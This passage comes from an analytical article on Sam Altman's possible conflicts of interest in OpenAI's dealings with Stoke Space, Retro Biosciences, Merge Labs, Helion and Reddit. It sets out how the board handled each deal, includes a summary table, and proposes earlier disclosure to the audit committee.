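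An acquisition would have created a more direct conflict of interest than a supply contract. If OpenAI had bought Stoke's shares, Altman's family office could have received cash at the price OpenAI agreed to. He could have recused himself from the final decision, but he had already picked the company and opened the talks. It is unclear whether he told OpenAI's directors about the stake beforehand.

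The idea had a plausible business case. Google was planning to launch satellites carrying its own AI chips, and OpenAI expected to need far more power. Stoke may also have been an obvious choice because few companies build reusable rockets. But when a chief executive finds a good supplier among his own investments, he should be able to show that someone else looked at the alternatives, and there is no public evidence that anyone did.

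### Retro Biosciences and Merge Labs

Altman put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which aims to add ten years to the human lifespan. His stake was worth $258 million at the end of 2025, after the company formed a partnership with OpenAI. Wallstreetcn argued that the association with OpenAI's technology drove up Retro's value, but the figures only weakly support that, because a 43% gain over several years is not unusual for a startup investment and Altman may have made it without OpenAI's help.

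Retro still deserves attention because a small company could benefit greatly from access to OpenAI's models and researchers. A research partnership is also harder to value than a purchase of electricity or chips, whose price the directors could compare with other offers. For a partnership, they would have to estimate what the time of OpenAI's researchers was worth and settle who would own any discoveries. It is unclear who proposed the partnership, who approved it or what OpenAI got in return.

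Merge Labs presents a different problem because Altman has no shares in it. He helped found the company and sits on its board. Merge is developing brain-computer interfaces and competes with Musk's Neuralink. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was backing Merge and that the two would work together on AI.

Because Altman has no equity in Merge, he does not gain directly if OpenAI pays too much. But as a Merge director he must put Merge's interests first when acting for it, and as OpenAI's chief executive he must do the same for OpenAI. He may also want a company he helped to create to succeed, especially against Musk. A disclosure form covering only shares would not reveal these interests, so the board would also need to ask about directorships and founding roles. It is not clear who represented OpenAI when it decided to back Merge.

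### Where the procedure made a difference

The dealings differ most in how much is known about the people who made each decision.

| Dealing | Who proposed it | Altman's part | Who decided for OpenAI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helion supply proposal, late 2022 | Altman | Vouched for it but did not vote | The board | No signed agreement until 2024 |
| Reddit, May 2024 | Came out of mediation | Helped to negotiate | Independent directors, according to OpenAI | Signed |
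| Helion power, 2024 | Unclear | Says he recused himself | Unclear | Signed |
| Helion investment, probably late 2025 or early 2026 | Altman | Pushed for it, without a formal say | Unclear | Refused |
| Helion power, March 2026 | Unclear | Says he recused himself | Unclear | Signed |
| Cerebras, December 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Signed |
| Stoke Space, 2025 | Altman | Approached the company | No decision reported | Talks ended |
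| Retro Biosciences | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Partnership |
| Merge Labs, announced January 2026 | Unclear | Helped to found it and sits on its board | Unclear | OpenAI backed it |

OpenAI's refusal to invest $500 million in Helion is the best evidence that it can turn Altman down when his own money is involved. Altman wanted the investment and stood to gain billions on paper. It is unclear whether the conflict policy was responsible. If independent directors rejected the proposal after a proper review, the reforms did what the board had promised, but OpenAI might have refused without them if sceptical staff or a shortage of cash stopped the proposal earlier. In March 2026 the company was also telling staff to concentrate on products for professionals and businesses, which made a large bet on fusion less attractive regardless of Altman's stake.

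It is also hard to show that the reforms changed how OpenAI handles Helion. In 2022 Altman proposed a deal, disclosed his interest and did not vote. He did much the same with the investment proposal about three years later, after the board had strengthened its policy. There may have been important differences out of public view, such as an audit committee review or outside advice.

With Reddit, the procedure covered only the approval. The directors could have rejected the terms, but they had chosen to let Altman, a large Reddit shareholder, help shape them. They could have limited him to briefing Lightcap's team. Some people might defend his larger role as a sensible exception because he understood the dispute better than anyone else, but a briefing would have given OpenAI his knowledge without having him negotiate with a company he partly owned.

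The conflict at Stoke Space began even earlier in the process. No contract reached the directors, so a rule covering only approvals would not have affected Altman's approach to the company or his request to SoftBank. In both cases he used his position as OpenAI's chief executive, or at least the influence that came with it, in a conversation that could benefit his own investments.

The known cases are not a fair sample of how OpenAI handles conflicts of interest. Journalists and Musk's lawyers looked for deals that seemed suspicious, and they would be unlikely to hear of a proposal that the audit committee quietly rejected. Altman may also have decided not to propose deals with some companies because he knew the directors would object. But outsiders can identify only some of his investments, so there may be dealings that nobody has noticed.

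The board could cover much of what the approval stage misses by requiring Altman to tell the audit committee before he, or anyone acting for him, first discusses an OpenAI deal with a company in which he or his family has an interest, and before he asks an OpenAI investor to invest in such a company. An independent director could then decide who should hold the conversation. This would slow Altman down a little, but the Helion, Stoke and SoftBank matters were all large enough to justify telling the committee first.
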